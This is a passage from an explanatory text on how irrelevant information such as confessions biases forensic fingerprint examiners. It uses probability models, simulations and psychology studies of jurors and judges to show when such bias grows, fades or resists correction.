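0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × (0.70/0.85) = 0.30 + 0.70 = 1

She believes that, among people who left traces, a share of 0.30 have the trait and 0.70 do not, and these shares must add up to 1. With several independent traits, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so it is still 1.

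An average of 1 does not mean that a typical suspect gets a correct judgement. When factors multiply, the average of their logarithms is a better guide to what usually happens, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying factors. Here it is

0.15 × ln 2 + 0.85 × ln 0.82 ≈ 0.10 − 0.17 ≈ −0.06

A negative value means the odds tend to shrink, by about 6 per cent for each trait. The table shows what happens after ten traits.

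| Traits present, out of ten | Share of suspects | Combined bias factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.14 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 13% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4% | 5.0 |
| 5 or more | 1% | 12 or more |

About 82 per cent of suspects end up with odds that are too low, while a small minority end up with odds so much too high that they bring the average back to 1. With more traits the errors spread further apart, and after a hundred the typical suspect's odds would be about 1/450 of the correct value. So the bias keeps growing for most suspects, as Cuellar and colleagues predict, but towards exclusion. Guilty people would benefit most often, but the few innocent people who happened to have many of the traits would be in serious danger.

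This drift towards exclusion also depends on which percentage the examiner gets wrong. Suppose the examiner is right that 15 per cent of the people who left traces have the trait, but believes that only 7.5 per cent of the others do. The believed ratio for a suspect with the trait is again 2. For a suspect without it, however, δ is now 0.85/0.925, or 0.92, which is too small a reduction to make up for the doubling. The average factor rises to 1.08 and the average logarithm to about +0.03, so the typical suspect's odds drift slowly upwards. In this respect, an examiner who underestimates how many innocent people have a trait is more dangerous to suspects than one who overestimates how many guilty people have it.

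The bias grows steadily towards guilt only if the examiner hears mainly incriminating facts or her errors share a direction. Both conditions are plausible in police work. A case file is more likely to mention a criminal record than to list all the suspicious traits that the suspect lacks. A careful reader would take a trait's absence from the file as a sign that the suspect lacks it. If the examiner instead treats an unmentioned trait as no information, she multiplies the odds by 1 when she should multiply them by 0.82, and nothing offsets the doublings from the traits that are mentioned. In the original example, the average factor for each trait becomes 1.15, so after ten traits the odds are about four times too high on average, and they are not too low for anyone.

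The way detectives find suspects can have a similar effect. In the burglary illustration, a prior conviction had a ratio of 40. Suppose the detectives looked only at people with convictions. Every suspect they send to the laboratory then has a conviction, guilty or not, so the true ratio among these suspects is 1. An examiner who still uses 40 has a bias factor of 40, even though her population figures are correct.

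Errors share a direction if, for example, the examiner trusts the police too much and overestimates every fact they offer against a suspect. If she instead overestimates confessions but underestimates criminal records, some of her factors are above 1 and others below it, so they partly cancel. An alibi she takes too seriously, with a factor of 1/2, would exactly cancel one of the traits that doubled her odds, and she would be back at the correct figure by luck.

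The 2021 preprint therefore goes too far when it states without qualification that the bias will continue to increase. *A Probabilistic Formalisation Of Contextual Bias* (Cuellar, Mauro and Luby, 2022), the journal version, has a more cautious title and abstract. The preprint's subtitle included the phrase "evidence that examiner bias leads to systemic bias", and its abstract stated that minor early biases "lead to" large ones by the time of the verdict. The journal version omits "evidence" from the subtitle and uses "can lead to" in the abstract. That wording refers to the whole path from laboratory to verdict, but it also fits a single examiner, since the model shows that the examiner's bias can grow and that nothing in the calculation rules this out.

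### Accurate beliefs about irrelevant facts

An examiner with accurate beliefs about a fact has a bias factor of 1. If she also knows how the facts in the file are related, her combined factor stays at 1 no matter how many she reads. So in this model, irrelevant information harms only people who are wrong about what it implies.

That conclusion follows from what the model counts as correct. Cuellar and colleagues have examiners work out posterior odds, so their "true likelihood ratio" covers both the prints and the irrelevant fact. In the invented case that ratio is 20,000, while the prints alone support 1,000. The National Commission on Forensic Science holds that forensic scientists should rely solely on task-relevant information, which here means the prints. An examiner who gives the confession exactly the right weight has a bias factor of 1 but still reports a figure 20 times too high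 for the prints. If the fact-finder then counts the confession again, the odds come out at 4,000 to 1, when the evidence supports 200 to 1.

The two standards can give opposite directions for the error. Suppose a sceptical examiner thinks a confession multiplies the odds by only 5. Her δ is 5/20, or 1/4, which is a bias in the suspect's favour under the model. But she reports 5,000 when the prints alone support 1,000, which is a bias against him. An examiner can recover the judgement that the prints alone support only by giving the fact a ratio of exactly 1, whatever its true ratio. In the example about race, the true ratio is already 1, so the two standards agree.

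Bias, in the sense of departure from what the prints alone support, can therefore build up even if an examiner believes nothing false. If she included three independent facts that each truly make guilt five times more likely, they would multiply her figure by 125. She might well be right about the suspect, but the figure would no longer measure the strength of the fingerprint evidence.

### Filling in a blurred trace

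In all these examples the examiner reads the prints correctly and is wrong only about the other facts. Cuellar and colleagues also describe an error in reading the prints, which they call imputation bias, after the statistical term for filling gaps in data with estimates. A crime-scene trace is often blurred or incomplete, whereas the police can retake a poor reference print from a suspect. After studying the clear reference print, an examiner may think she sees its features in the blurred parts of the trace. Dror, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, describe the reference material in such cases as a "target" that drives the comparison, so the examiner works backward from the suspect to the evidence.

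Cuellar and colleagues use a simple example with six positions on a print. Each position is 1 if it contains a feature, such as the end of a ridge, and 0 if it does not.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference print | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trace, if it were complete | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trace as the examiner sees it | ? | ? | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 |
| Trace after she fills the gaps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

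The complete trace would agree with the reference print in four of the six positions, but the examiner can see only three, two of which agree. If she copies the missing values from the reference print, she finds agreement in five of six. Two of the three copied values are correct, but the one at position 2 erases a real difference between the prints.

The effect on the likelihood ratio follows from splitting the evidence again. Let x be the reference print and y the trace. The appearance of the reference print does not normally depend on whether the suspect left the trace, so the strength of the comparison comes from how well the trace fits it:

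P(y | x, H) / P(y | x, A)

The examiner unknowingly replaces y with a filled-in version, y*, which resembles x at least as closely as the real trace does. Cuellar and colleagues argue that this makes the trace look more probable if the suspect left it and less probable if somebody else did. The trace doesn't always look less probable if somebody else left it, since the examiner might fill a gap with a blank, and blanks are common on anybody's prints. The ratio still rises whenever she turns a real difference into an agreement, provided that agreement is more likely between two prints from the same finger than between prints from different fingers. This inflation of the ratio is a second bias factor, which multiplies the one for irrelevant facts.

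To illustrate the size of the error, Cuellar and colleagues simulated two unrelated prints as grids of 50 cells, each with about 15 features placed at random, and then hid a quarter of the trace. The complete prints shared five features, about as many as chance would produce, and three of the five were in the visible part. An examiner who filled in the hidden cells from the reference print would count eight. On their simplified reporting scale, three to six shared features are inconclusive and seven to eleven support a common source. The examiner who filled in the hidden cells would therefore report support for a common source, while an examiner who used only the visible part, or one who could see the whole trace, would call the comparison inconclusive.

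To turn this into a likelihood ratio, suppose that two prints from the same finger agree in 95 per cent of cells. If unrelated prints each have features in 30 per cent of their cells, they agree in 58 per cent, because both have a feature in 9 per cent and neither has one in 49 per cent. Each visible cell that agrees then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.58, or about 1.6. A hidden cell provides no evidence, so its ratio should be 1. If the examiner fills in 12 hidden cells and counts each as a real agreement, her ratio is too high by a factor of (0.95/0.58)¹², or about 370. Cuellar and colleagues think an examiner is unlikely to fill in every hidden cell, but filling in even three this way would make the ratio more than four times too high.

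An examiner can make this error without any false belief about criminal records or confessions. Knowing exactly how many innocent people have a record does not help her make out a blurred patch. The two kinds of bias can also reinforce each other, because someone who already expects a match has more reason to see one in the blur.

Filling gaps in the trace from the reference print always makes the trace look more like the suspect's print, so it can also bias cases in the same direction, which random facts don't do. In the simulation with the trait of frequency 0.15, Cuellar and colleagues assume that when a quarter of the trace is missing, filling the gaps multiplies the ratio by 1.25, or by 1.75 if the suspect has the trait. The total factor is then 2 × 1.75 = 3.5 for a suspect with the trait and 0.82 × 1.25 ≈ 1.03 for one without it. The average over all suspects rises from 1 to 1.4, and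 the small bias in favour of people who lack the trait disappears. These multipliers are invented, and the model leaves out the opposite error, in which an examiner who expects an exclusion mistakes blur for differences.

Imputation on a single trace is limited because the examiner eventually runs out of gaps to fill, whereas a case file can always contain another irrelevant fact. The limit is looser in practice than in the model. The model assumes that the examiner leaves the visible parts of the trace alone, but the first examiner in the Mayfield case did not.

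## Can later evidence outweigh an early bias?

An examiner whose odds are 32 times too high can still reach the right conclusion if enough good evidence arrives afterwards. The bias multiplies her odds once. If that factor then stays fixed, it has the same effect as a wrong prior. Starting at 1 to 100 and multiplying by 32 gives the same odds as wrongly starting at 32 to 100. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, and there is no limit to how far they can move as evidence accumulates.

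Suppose the suspect is innocent and the correct odds that he is the source are even, but irrelevant facts have led the examiner to put them at 32 to 1. The police then find three more prints that the culprit left, and each comparison gives a result four times as probable if the suspect is not the source. Together the three results divide her odds by 4³, or 64. Her odds are now 1 to 2, so she leans towards the correct conclusion. An unbiased colleague would be at 1 to 64, so her odds are still 32 times too high. After ten such results, she would be at 1 to about 33,000 and her colleague at 1 to about a million, and both would exclude the suspect.

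A fixed bias therefore costs a delay. If each new item favours the truth by a factor r, the number of extra items needed to offset a bias factor δ is

ln δ / ln r

which is 2.5 for a bias of 32 and items of strength 4. Real evidence is mixed, but the same reasoning holds on average. In Shanteau's experiment with beads, ten draws from the mostly white box typically give seven white beads and three red ones. The surplus of four white beads multiplies the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so roughly ten draws would make up for a bias of 32 towards the wrong box.

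Enough later evidence can correct the conclusion, but it doesn't correct the expert's figure. The likelihood ratio an expert reports for one print is still 32 times too high, however much other evidence there is. The court may still reach the right verdict, but it needs more evidence than it would have with an accurate report.

### What the convergence theorem requires

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result of this kind, about two people who start with different probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Nielsen and Stewart set out its conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Both people must learn the same endless sequence of evidence, which must eventually settle every question they have opinions about. The first person must also give zero probability to anything the second gives zero probability, a condition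 called absolute continuity. If all this holds, the first person is certain (assigns a probability of 1) that their opinions will merge, which means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink towards zero.

If the zero-probability condition holds in both directions, each person expects their opinions to merge. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe this as the case where the two agree on what events are possible. An examiner with a bias factor of 32 and an unbiased colleague meet this condition if they differ only in their odds, since both still think either hypothesis could be true. But if a detective's confidence led the examiner to rule out every other source, no later evidence could change her mind, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied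 by.

Opinions can be slow to merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts out expecting 11 per cent heads and the other 89 per cent. After 600 tosses they expect about 63.5 and 64.7 per cent, so they nearly agree about the next toss. But their probabilities for some statements about the coin still differ by 23 percentage points. This gap shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 14,000 tosses.

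Nielsen and Stewart warn against reading too much into the theorem. It describes what people are certain will happen, and those people may be wrong about which outcomes have zero probability. It also guarantees nothing after a finite amount of evidence, and the same evidence can move two reasonable people further apart. In one of their examples, one polling expert gives a party a 42 per cent chance of winning an election and another gives it 58 per cent. Both then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers her estimate to 33 per cent, while the second thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate of all and raises his to 67 per cent.

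Opinions move apart like this only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for one person and above 1 for the other. If a biased examiner and an unbiased colleague interpret each new item the same way, their odds move in the same direction by the same factor. Recovery from the early bias therefore depends less on its size than on whether more evidence arrives and whether the examiner interprets it correctly.

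### When the evidence runs out

A fingerprint examiner may have only one smudged print from a burglary, whereas someone testing a coin can toss it again. Once she has considered everything visible in the print, a second look supplies no new evidence and should leave the odds unchanged. At best, it reveals a feature she misread the first time.

An early bias can also make investigators less likely to find evidence that might correct it, because a confident identification gives them a reason to stop looking. The FBI could compare Daoud's fingerprints with the Madrid print only because the Spanish police had kept searching.

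The fact-finder can use any other evidence in the case, such as phone records or an alibi, to outweigh a biased fingerprint report. The examiner should not use it, because it is as irrelevant to her task as the confession.

### When the expert misreads new evidence

Even unlimited evidence may not help an examiner who interprets it in light of what she already believes. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, built a simple model of this. One of two hypotheses is true, and a person receives a series of independent signals, each pointing to the true hypothesis with probability θ, where θ is greater than one half. She correctly reads signals that agree with her current belief, but misreads each signal that contradicts it as support with probability q. Unaware of her misreading, she applies Bayes' rule to the signals as she has read them.

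Suppose her current belief is wrong. The next signal contradicts it with probability θ, and she then reads that signal correctly with probability 1 − q. So

probability that she registers a contradiction = θ(1 − q)

In all other cases she registers support, either because the signal really was misleading or because she misread it. Every signal she registers changes her odds by the same factor, in one direction or the other. Her wrong belief therefore tends to strengthen if

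θ(1 − q) < 1/2, or equivalently q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

Misreading just over one contrary signal in six is enough if signals are right 60 per cent of the time, but she would have to misread more than four in nine if they are right 90 per cent of the time. Rabin and Schrag likewise conclude that a person may become almost certain of a false hypothesis despite receiving an infinite amount of information.

The table applies the model, with θ at 0.6, to the examiner whose odds are 32 to 1 in the wrong direction when they should be even. Each signal changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so she must register nine more contradictions than confirmations before she favours the truth.

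| Contrary signals she misreads (q) | Chance that the next signal registers as a contradiction | Does she ever come to favour the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Yes, after 45 signals on average |
| 10% | 54% | Yes, after about 113 signals on average |
| 20% | 48% | 49% chance |
| 30% | 42% | 5% chance |
| 50% | 30% | Less than 0.1% chance |

A little misreading only delays the examiner's recovery from the bias. If the misreading rate, q, is above one in six, she may never recover, and her chance of recovering depends heavily on the size of the original bias. When q is 30 per cent, an examiner who needs only one net contradiction has a 72 per cent chance of recovering, compared with 5 per cent for one who needs nine.

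Rabin and Schrag also show that the hypothesis a person believes may be more likely to be wrong than right, given the signals she has registered. For example, let q be 50 per cent, and suppose someone with no initial opinion registers three signals for a hypothesis and then two against it. She counts a surplus of one and puts the odds at 1.5 to 1 in favour. But only the first signal in favour deserves full weight, because she had no belief to protect when she read it. Each of the next two might be a misread contradiction, so its likelihood ratio is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The two against are certainly genuine, since she never misreads in that direction. The correct odds are

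1.5 × 1.14² × (1/1.5)² ≈ 0.87

so the evidence slightly favours the other hypothesis. An observer who knew about her habit could work this out, but she cannot, because she thinks she read all five signals correctly.

The mechanism has some experimental support. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues studied how people judge financial advisers, and their results favour models in which people use unclear signals to confirm their current beliefs. Their participants were clients rather than experts. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's examiners explained away differences, which is at least consistent with the model. But nobody seems to have measured q for fingerprint examiners, so we don't know which row of the table describes them.

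Later evidence can correct most of an early error even when a person misreads some of it. In *Mathematical models of confirmation bias*, Baker (2022) considers someone who estimates a quantity and treats unwelcome observations as less reliable, without reversing their meaning. In one example, a person expects a blood pressure of 120, but the readings average 140 with a standard deviation of 10. She mildly discounts high readings, so her estimate rises to 138 and stays there. Her confidence keeps growing, and after 10,000 readings she would think her estimate accurate to about 0.1, although it is wrong by 2.

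In a variant of Baker's model, the discount depends on how far a reading lies above the person's current estimate. As the estimate falls, ordinary readings begin to look implausibly high, and the error grows as more arrive. The outcome therefore depends on the form of the discounting as well as its strength. Baker also points out that some discounting is reasonable, because published results are often less accurate than stated. An examiner with good reason to trust her identification can reasonably ask whether a contrary report contains a mistake. But if the identification rests partly on a confession, the early bias also makes her too sceptical of the report that could correct it.

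### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A careful, unbiased reader of new evidence can still go wrong if her model of how the evidence arises is false. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate, beliefs settle on the true value if the model is correct. Otherwise they end up confined to a set of values that may contain more than one, and they need not settle on any of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this work to more complex models and showed that beliefs concentrate on the possibilities the model allows that are closest to the truth, by a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

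The closest available possibility may be the wrong answer to the question that matters. The grid model of fingerprints from the previous section shows how. It assumed that two prints from the same finger agree in 95 per cent of cells and that prints from unrelated people agree in 58 per cent. Suppose a search of millions of prints has turned up an innocent man whose print resembles the trace unusually closely, agreeing in 85 per cent of cells. Neither hypothesis in the examiner's model describes him. Each agreeing cell multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.58, and each differing cell by 0.05/0.42. On a trace with 40 visible cells, 34 agree and 6 differ, giving

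(0.95/0.58)³⁴ × (0.05/0.42)⁶ ≈ 55

in favour of a common source. With 100 cells, the ratio would be about 22,000. She has read every cell correctly, but the clearer the trace, the more strongly she favours the wrong conclusion.

At 81 per cent agreement, the two hypotheses would fit almost equally badly. As she examined more cells, her odds would swing back and forth without settling, which is the kind of behaviour Berk described. To avoid these errors, she would need a third hypothesis, that the print belongs to a lookalike chosen by the computer.

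These examples use badly wrong assumptions, but small doubts can matter too. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about how often each signal occurs when a hypothesis is true can, under certain conditions, leave people in substantial disagreement after infinitely many signals. Fingerprint examiners who judge similarity by eye cannot know exactly how often prints from different fingers agree to a given degree, so they can't take eventual agreement for granted.

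### When the expert never learns the truth

Experience might correct an examiner's false beliefs about what a confession or a criminal record implies. If she thinks 30 per cent of people who leave traces have some trait, and the true figure is 15 per cent, she should discover the mistake over a long series of solved cases. Her bias factor for that trait would then shrink towards 1 in future cases, even if it was too late to correct earlier cases.

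Cuellar and colleagues give several reasons why later evidence may not outweigh an early bias in forensic science. An examiner works on a limited number of cases and seldom learns who left a print. She may treat a conviction as proof that she was right, but the jury may have convicted because of her testimony, in which case the verdict partly reflects her own opinion. They cite an estimate that about 6 per cent of convictions are wrongful, and most examiners would never learn which ones.

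A simulation in the paper illustrates the problem. An analyst firmly believes that about 60 per cent of offenders have a criminal record, which is far from the true figure. She then sees 100 convicted people and counts those with a record. In one version, all the convictions are correct, and her estimate moves towards the true figure. In the other, some are wrongful and the errors are biased, so her estimate still moves towards the true figure, but much more slowly. This result is milder than the paper's warning that each such wrongful conviction makes her more biased. Her bias would grow only if more than 60 per cent of the people she saw convicted had a record.

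The effect of wrongful convictions on the analyst's learning depends on how common they are. Suppose 30 per cent of offenders have records, but she believes 60 per cent do, as firmly as if she had already seen 100 offenders. After 100 correct convictions, she would have counted about 90 records among 200 people, or 45 per cent. If six of the convictions were wrongful and all six people had records, her estimate would be 47 per cent. At this error rate, her estimate remains too high mostly because she has seen too few cases. Wrongful convictions would slow her learning substantially only if they made up much more than 6 per cent of the total, which is possible if the convictions she learns from rest on her own mistaken identifications.

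False verdicts also limit how far she can recover. In the example of the trait with a true share of 15 per cent, suppose again that 6 per cent of convictions are wrongful and that everyone wrongly convicted has the trait. However many cases she sees, her estimate will approach

0.94 × 0.15 + 0.06 ≈ 0.20

Her bias factor for a suspect with the trait would fall from 2 to about 1.34, but not to 1. She would also learn from convictions only about people whom the courts found guilty. To learn how common the trait is among innocent suspects, which is the other term in the ratio, she would have to follow people who drop out of the investigation.

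A weather forecaster is much better placed, since she finds out the next day whether it rained, and her forecast doesn't affect the weather. Yet quick and accurate feedback does not always remove an early bias. Equity analysts forecast companies' earnings and can compare each forecast with the figure the company later reports. In *First Impression Bias*, Hirshleifer, Lourie and colleagues (2021) found that analysts' forecasts were too optimistic for companies that had done particularly well in the year before the analyst began to follow them, and too pessimistic for those that had done particularly badly. This may be because an analyst can blame a single disappointing result on bad luck. The pattern is visible only when someone groups many forecasts by how each company was doing when the analyst first encountered it.

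## Can an expert remove the influence by reasoning about it?

A fingerprint examiner who has heard about a confession may try to work out how much it influenced her and subtract that amount from her rating of the match. To do this, she needs to know how strongly the prints support a match and how much the confession added, but her own judgement reflects only the two combined.

### One number, two unknowns

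Suppose she starts from even prior odds, and measure her bias against what the prints alone support. Then

reported odds = odds the prints support × bias factor

If an expert reports odds of 200 to 1, the prints may support those odds, with a bias factor of 1. They may equally support odds of 20 to 1, with a bias factor of 10, or 1,000 to 1, with a bias factor of 1/5. She can't tell which by checking her arithmetic, because the odds and the bias factor multiply to 200 in every case.

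An invented example shows how much she has lost. Suppose the prints support a value of either 20 or 200, with equal probability. Suppose also that her bias factor is equally likely to be 1 or 10, regardless of the prints. The four combinations are then equally likely.

| Odds the prints support | Bias factor | Reported odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 |

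A report of 20 or 2,000 shows for certain what the prints support. But half of all reports are 200, and for those the two possible answers are equally likely. Anyone who has only the report can therefore be right at most 75 per cent of the time. The answer contains one bit of information, and the report supplies half a bit on average.

Further thought about the report cannot increase that half a bit of information. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, a revised judgement that depends only on the first cannot contain more information about the trace than the first did. The examiner may recalculate or reconsider, but she will still be right at most 75 per cent of the time.

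Some kinds of improvement are still possible under the theorem. If the examiner learns that she tends to overstate, she can lower all her figures. In the example, dividing every report by about 3.2 (the square root of 10) would make her overestimates and underestimates balance, but every report would then be wrong by that factor.

To recover the right figure, she needs information from outside the report. If she knew that her bias factor in this case was 10, she could divide by 10, but nobody has measured such a factor for a real examiner. A laboratory that tried would probably get an average over many cases, which could correct the average error but would help little with any single case. She could also use a record of her judgement from before she heard about the confession, or a fresh examination by a colleague who doesn't know about it.

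The examiner still has the prints, and the theorem does not limit someone who goes back to the evidence. If she had written down 1,000 for the prints and 20 for the confession, she could cross out the 20. But fingerprint examiners usually form one overall impression, so she has no separate figure to cross out. She can look at the prints again, but she will still know about the confession. Psychologists have studied how well people set such knowledge aside.

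### What a correction requires

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke write that a person can correct an unwanted influence only if she is aware of it, wants to correct it, knows its direction and size, and can adjust her judgement by that amount. They also reviewed studies that had warned people about a bias. *Overcoming Bias* quotes them as calling the results "seemingly contradictory". Some warnings removed the bias, while others led people to correct too little, too much or not at all. One would expect such mixed results if different studies met different conditions.

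Experts must be aware of a bias to correct it, but many forensic examiners do not think bias influences their own judgements. In 2017 Jeff Kukucka and colleagues published a survey of 403 examiners in 21 countries. Of these, 71 per cent agreed that cognitive bias was a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, 52 per cent said so about their own discipline, and 26 per cent thought that it influenced their own judgements. Psychologists call this pattern the bias blind spot. The questions were not quite parallel, since a person can worry about bias in a field without thinking that it affects most people there.

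Most of the examiners in the survey also believed they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower. *Biased and Biasing* calls the belief in willpower an "illusion of control". People can also feel influenced by information that hardly changes their conclusions, as Hall and Player's fingerprint experts did with the murder report.

### Instructions to disregard

Courts routinely try to make jurors both aware of an improper influence and motivated to resist it. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge identifies it and orders them to ignore it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, and the instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the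 effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling.

The reason given for disregarding information can greatly affect how much it influences people. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment by Kassin and Sommers in which students read about a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. The evidence was weak apart from a recorded telephone call in which he incriminated himself. Among students who never learned of the call, 24 per cent convicted him. When the judge admitted the recording, 79 per cent convicted. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55 per cent convicted, but when the judge excluded it because the words were unintelligible, 24 per cent did.

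So people can disregard information completely, at least when they learn that it is worthless. The students who heard about the missing warrant had no reason to think the recording worthless, and they went on using it, presumably because they believed it. An examiner who knows of a confession is in much the same position. The confession may well be true, and she may think that using it will make her right more often. In most cases, then, she has no explanation that discredits it. Someone could tell her instead that the court will count the confession separately, but that reason is procedural, like the one about the warrant.

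Other experiments on mock jurors conflict. Pickel found that a legal explanation did not help, and some instructions have increased the influence of the information. In an early study with 30 mock juries, juries told that the defendant in a car accident had no insurance awarded the plaintiff $33,000 on average. The average was $37,000 when juries learned that he was insured and nobody objected, and $46,000 when there was an objection and the judge told them to disregard the insurance. The objection may have drawn attention to the insurance, or the jurors may have resented being told how to think. With so few juries, chance may also explain part of the difference. Wistrich and colleagues found mixed results across studies, including some in which jurors completely ignored the evidence they were told to disregard.

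### How much to take off

An examiner who is willing to correct her judgement still has to decide how large the correction should be. Suppose the prints support a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and the confession has raised her estimate to 2,000. If she guesses that it inflated her estimate tenfold and divides by 10, she gets 200, which is too low by a factor of five, when her original estimate was too high by only a factor of two. If the confession had not affected her estimate, the same correction would reduce it from the correct 1,000 to 100.

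People can overcorrect. In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), participants encountered words that suggested a favourable or unfavourable trait, then judged a person whose behaviour was ambiguous. The words usually shifted judgements towards the trait they suggested, but when the experimenters reminded participants of the words, judgements shifted away from it. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* reports that jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they favour the defendant. Sommers and Kassin found this mainly among mock jurors who enjoy effortful thinking, so careful people may be more prone to overcorrecting.

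An examiner who overcorrects for a confession gives too little weight to good evidence against guilty suspects. She may think she has solved the problem, because she remembers making an effort and cannot tell that she went too far. A laboratory that measured only its examiners' average bias might miss her error, because a colleague's bias in the opposite direction could offset it.

### Why adjusting is hard

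Trying not to think about something tends to bring it to mind. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, students told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. When later told to think of the bear, they reported it more often than students who had been told to think of it from the start. Wegner's explanation is that people can check that they are avoiding a thought only by keeping it in mind for comparison. But people do not usually do what they are trying to avoid, as Wegner (2009) notes. Such errors are more likely under mental load, such as when someone is doing another demanding task at the same time.

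The white bear is also an imperfect model for the examiner, who can remember the confession and still give it no weight. Her greater difficulty is that the confession may already have changed other things she believes. Wistrich and colleagues describe an experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard in which students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. The researchers then revealed that all the notes were fake and the scores meaningless. Students given high scores still expected to do better at a real version of the task than those given low ones. Many had found reasons for their supposed results. One attributed her success to her love of the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who had killed herself, and she still believed this explanation after learning that her score was meaningless.

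Golding and Hauselt measured how much of an influence remains after a correction. Participants rated a teaching assistant's niceness on a ten-point scale. Some of them had first heard something unpleasant about her from another student.

| What participants heard | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing unpleasant | 9.33 |
| An unpleasant story | 6.58 |
| The story, then "I probably shouldn't have told you" | 6.71 |
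| The story, then news that it was about someone else | 8.09 |

A request for discretion changed almost nothing. Learning that the story was about someone else removed just over half of its effect, even though nobody could then have thought it counted against her.

A feature that a fingerprint examiner marks on the trace plays the same role as the student's explanation. If the confession leads her to see a ridge ending in a blurred patch, she may later discount the confession but still count the ridge ending, which now looks like independent evidence from the print. Gilbert and Osborne, in *Thinking Backward*, found a similar limit in experiments on how people judge others. Participants who had been too busy to take a person's circumstances into account could sometimes correct their first impression afterwards, but not the further conclusions they had already drawn from it.

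### Judges who had to ignore what they knew

Judges ought to be unusually good at disregarding information they should not use. They know why the rules exclude certain evidence and have practice applying them, and the law generally presumes that they can disregard it. Wistrich and colleagues gave short written cases to 265 American judges at training conferences. For each case, some judges received only the admissible evidence, while others also received information they had to disregard. In several cases, the judges themselves ruled on whether to exclude it.

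| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges without the information | Judges who had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his own lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1.40 million | $0.61 million |
| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million to settle | Average damages | $0.81 million | $2.21 million |
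| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a defendant disclosed under a promise of protection | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun that a search had uncovered | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession obtained in breach of the right to a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The figures for the confession come from Bauer's (2011) summary in *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations*. The old convictions had only a marginally significant effect, and neither the search results nor the confession had a significant effect. In the other five comparisons, the forbidden information clearly changed decisions.

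The percentages in the top two rows leave out judges who heard the information and chose to admit it. In the case of the lawyer's conversation, about a third of the judges who heard the information did so. Those judges presumably thought it more important than their colleagues did, so the comparison is more likely to understate the influence than to exaggerate it.

An earlier version of the sexual assault case shows how an influence can go unnoticed. The evidence of guilt was so weak that only four of 33 judges convicted without the sexual history, and one of 33 did with it. There were too few convictions to detect an effect on the verdicts, but judges who had read the sexual history were significantly more confident in their acquittals. Similarly, a fingerprint examiner might reach the right conclusion and believe that she had ignored the confession, even though it had made her more certain.

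The two failures to find an effect are encouraging, but less conclusive than they look. Wistrich and colleagues calculate that their test using the search case had an 87 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting one of ten points. The information may therefore have influenced a few judges or none. Both cases also involved constitutional rights, which judges may take particularly seriously. The law on searches requires a judge to consider what the officer knew beforehand, and a specific question like this may be easier to answer fairly than a general one about guilt or damages.

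These judges were deciding hypothetical cases, and they might try harder when a real person's liberty is at stake. Yet most of them had just read a reminder of the rule or applied it themselves, so they had more help than an examiner usually gets when a detective mentions a confession in passing. Wistrich and colleagues also doubt that judges can tell which information they are able to ignore. Some judges saw the danger and wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case involving the lawyer's conversation, including one who drew and ticked an extra box for that answer.

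### Deliberate techniques

Specific instructions reduce bias more than an appeal to be fair. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with firm views on capital punishment two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Participants asked to be as objective as possible still judged the study that supported their own side to be better. The bias largely disappeared when other participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had favoured the other side.

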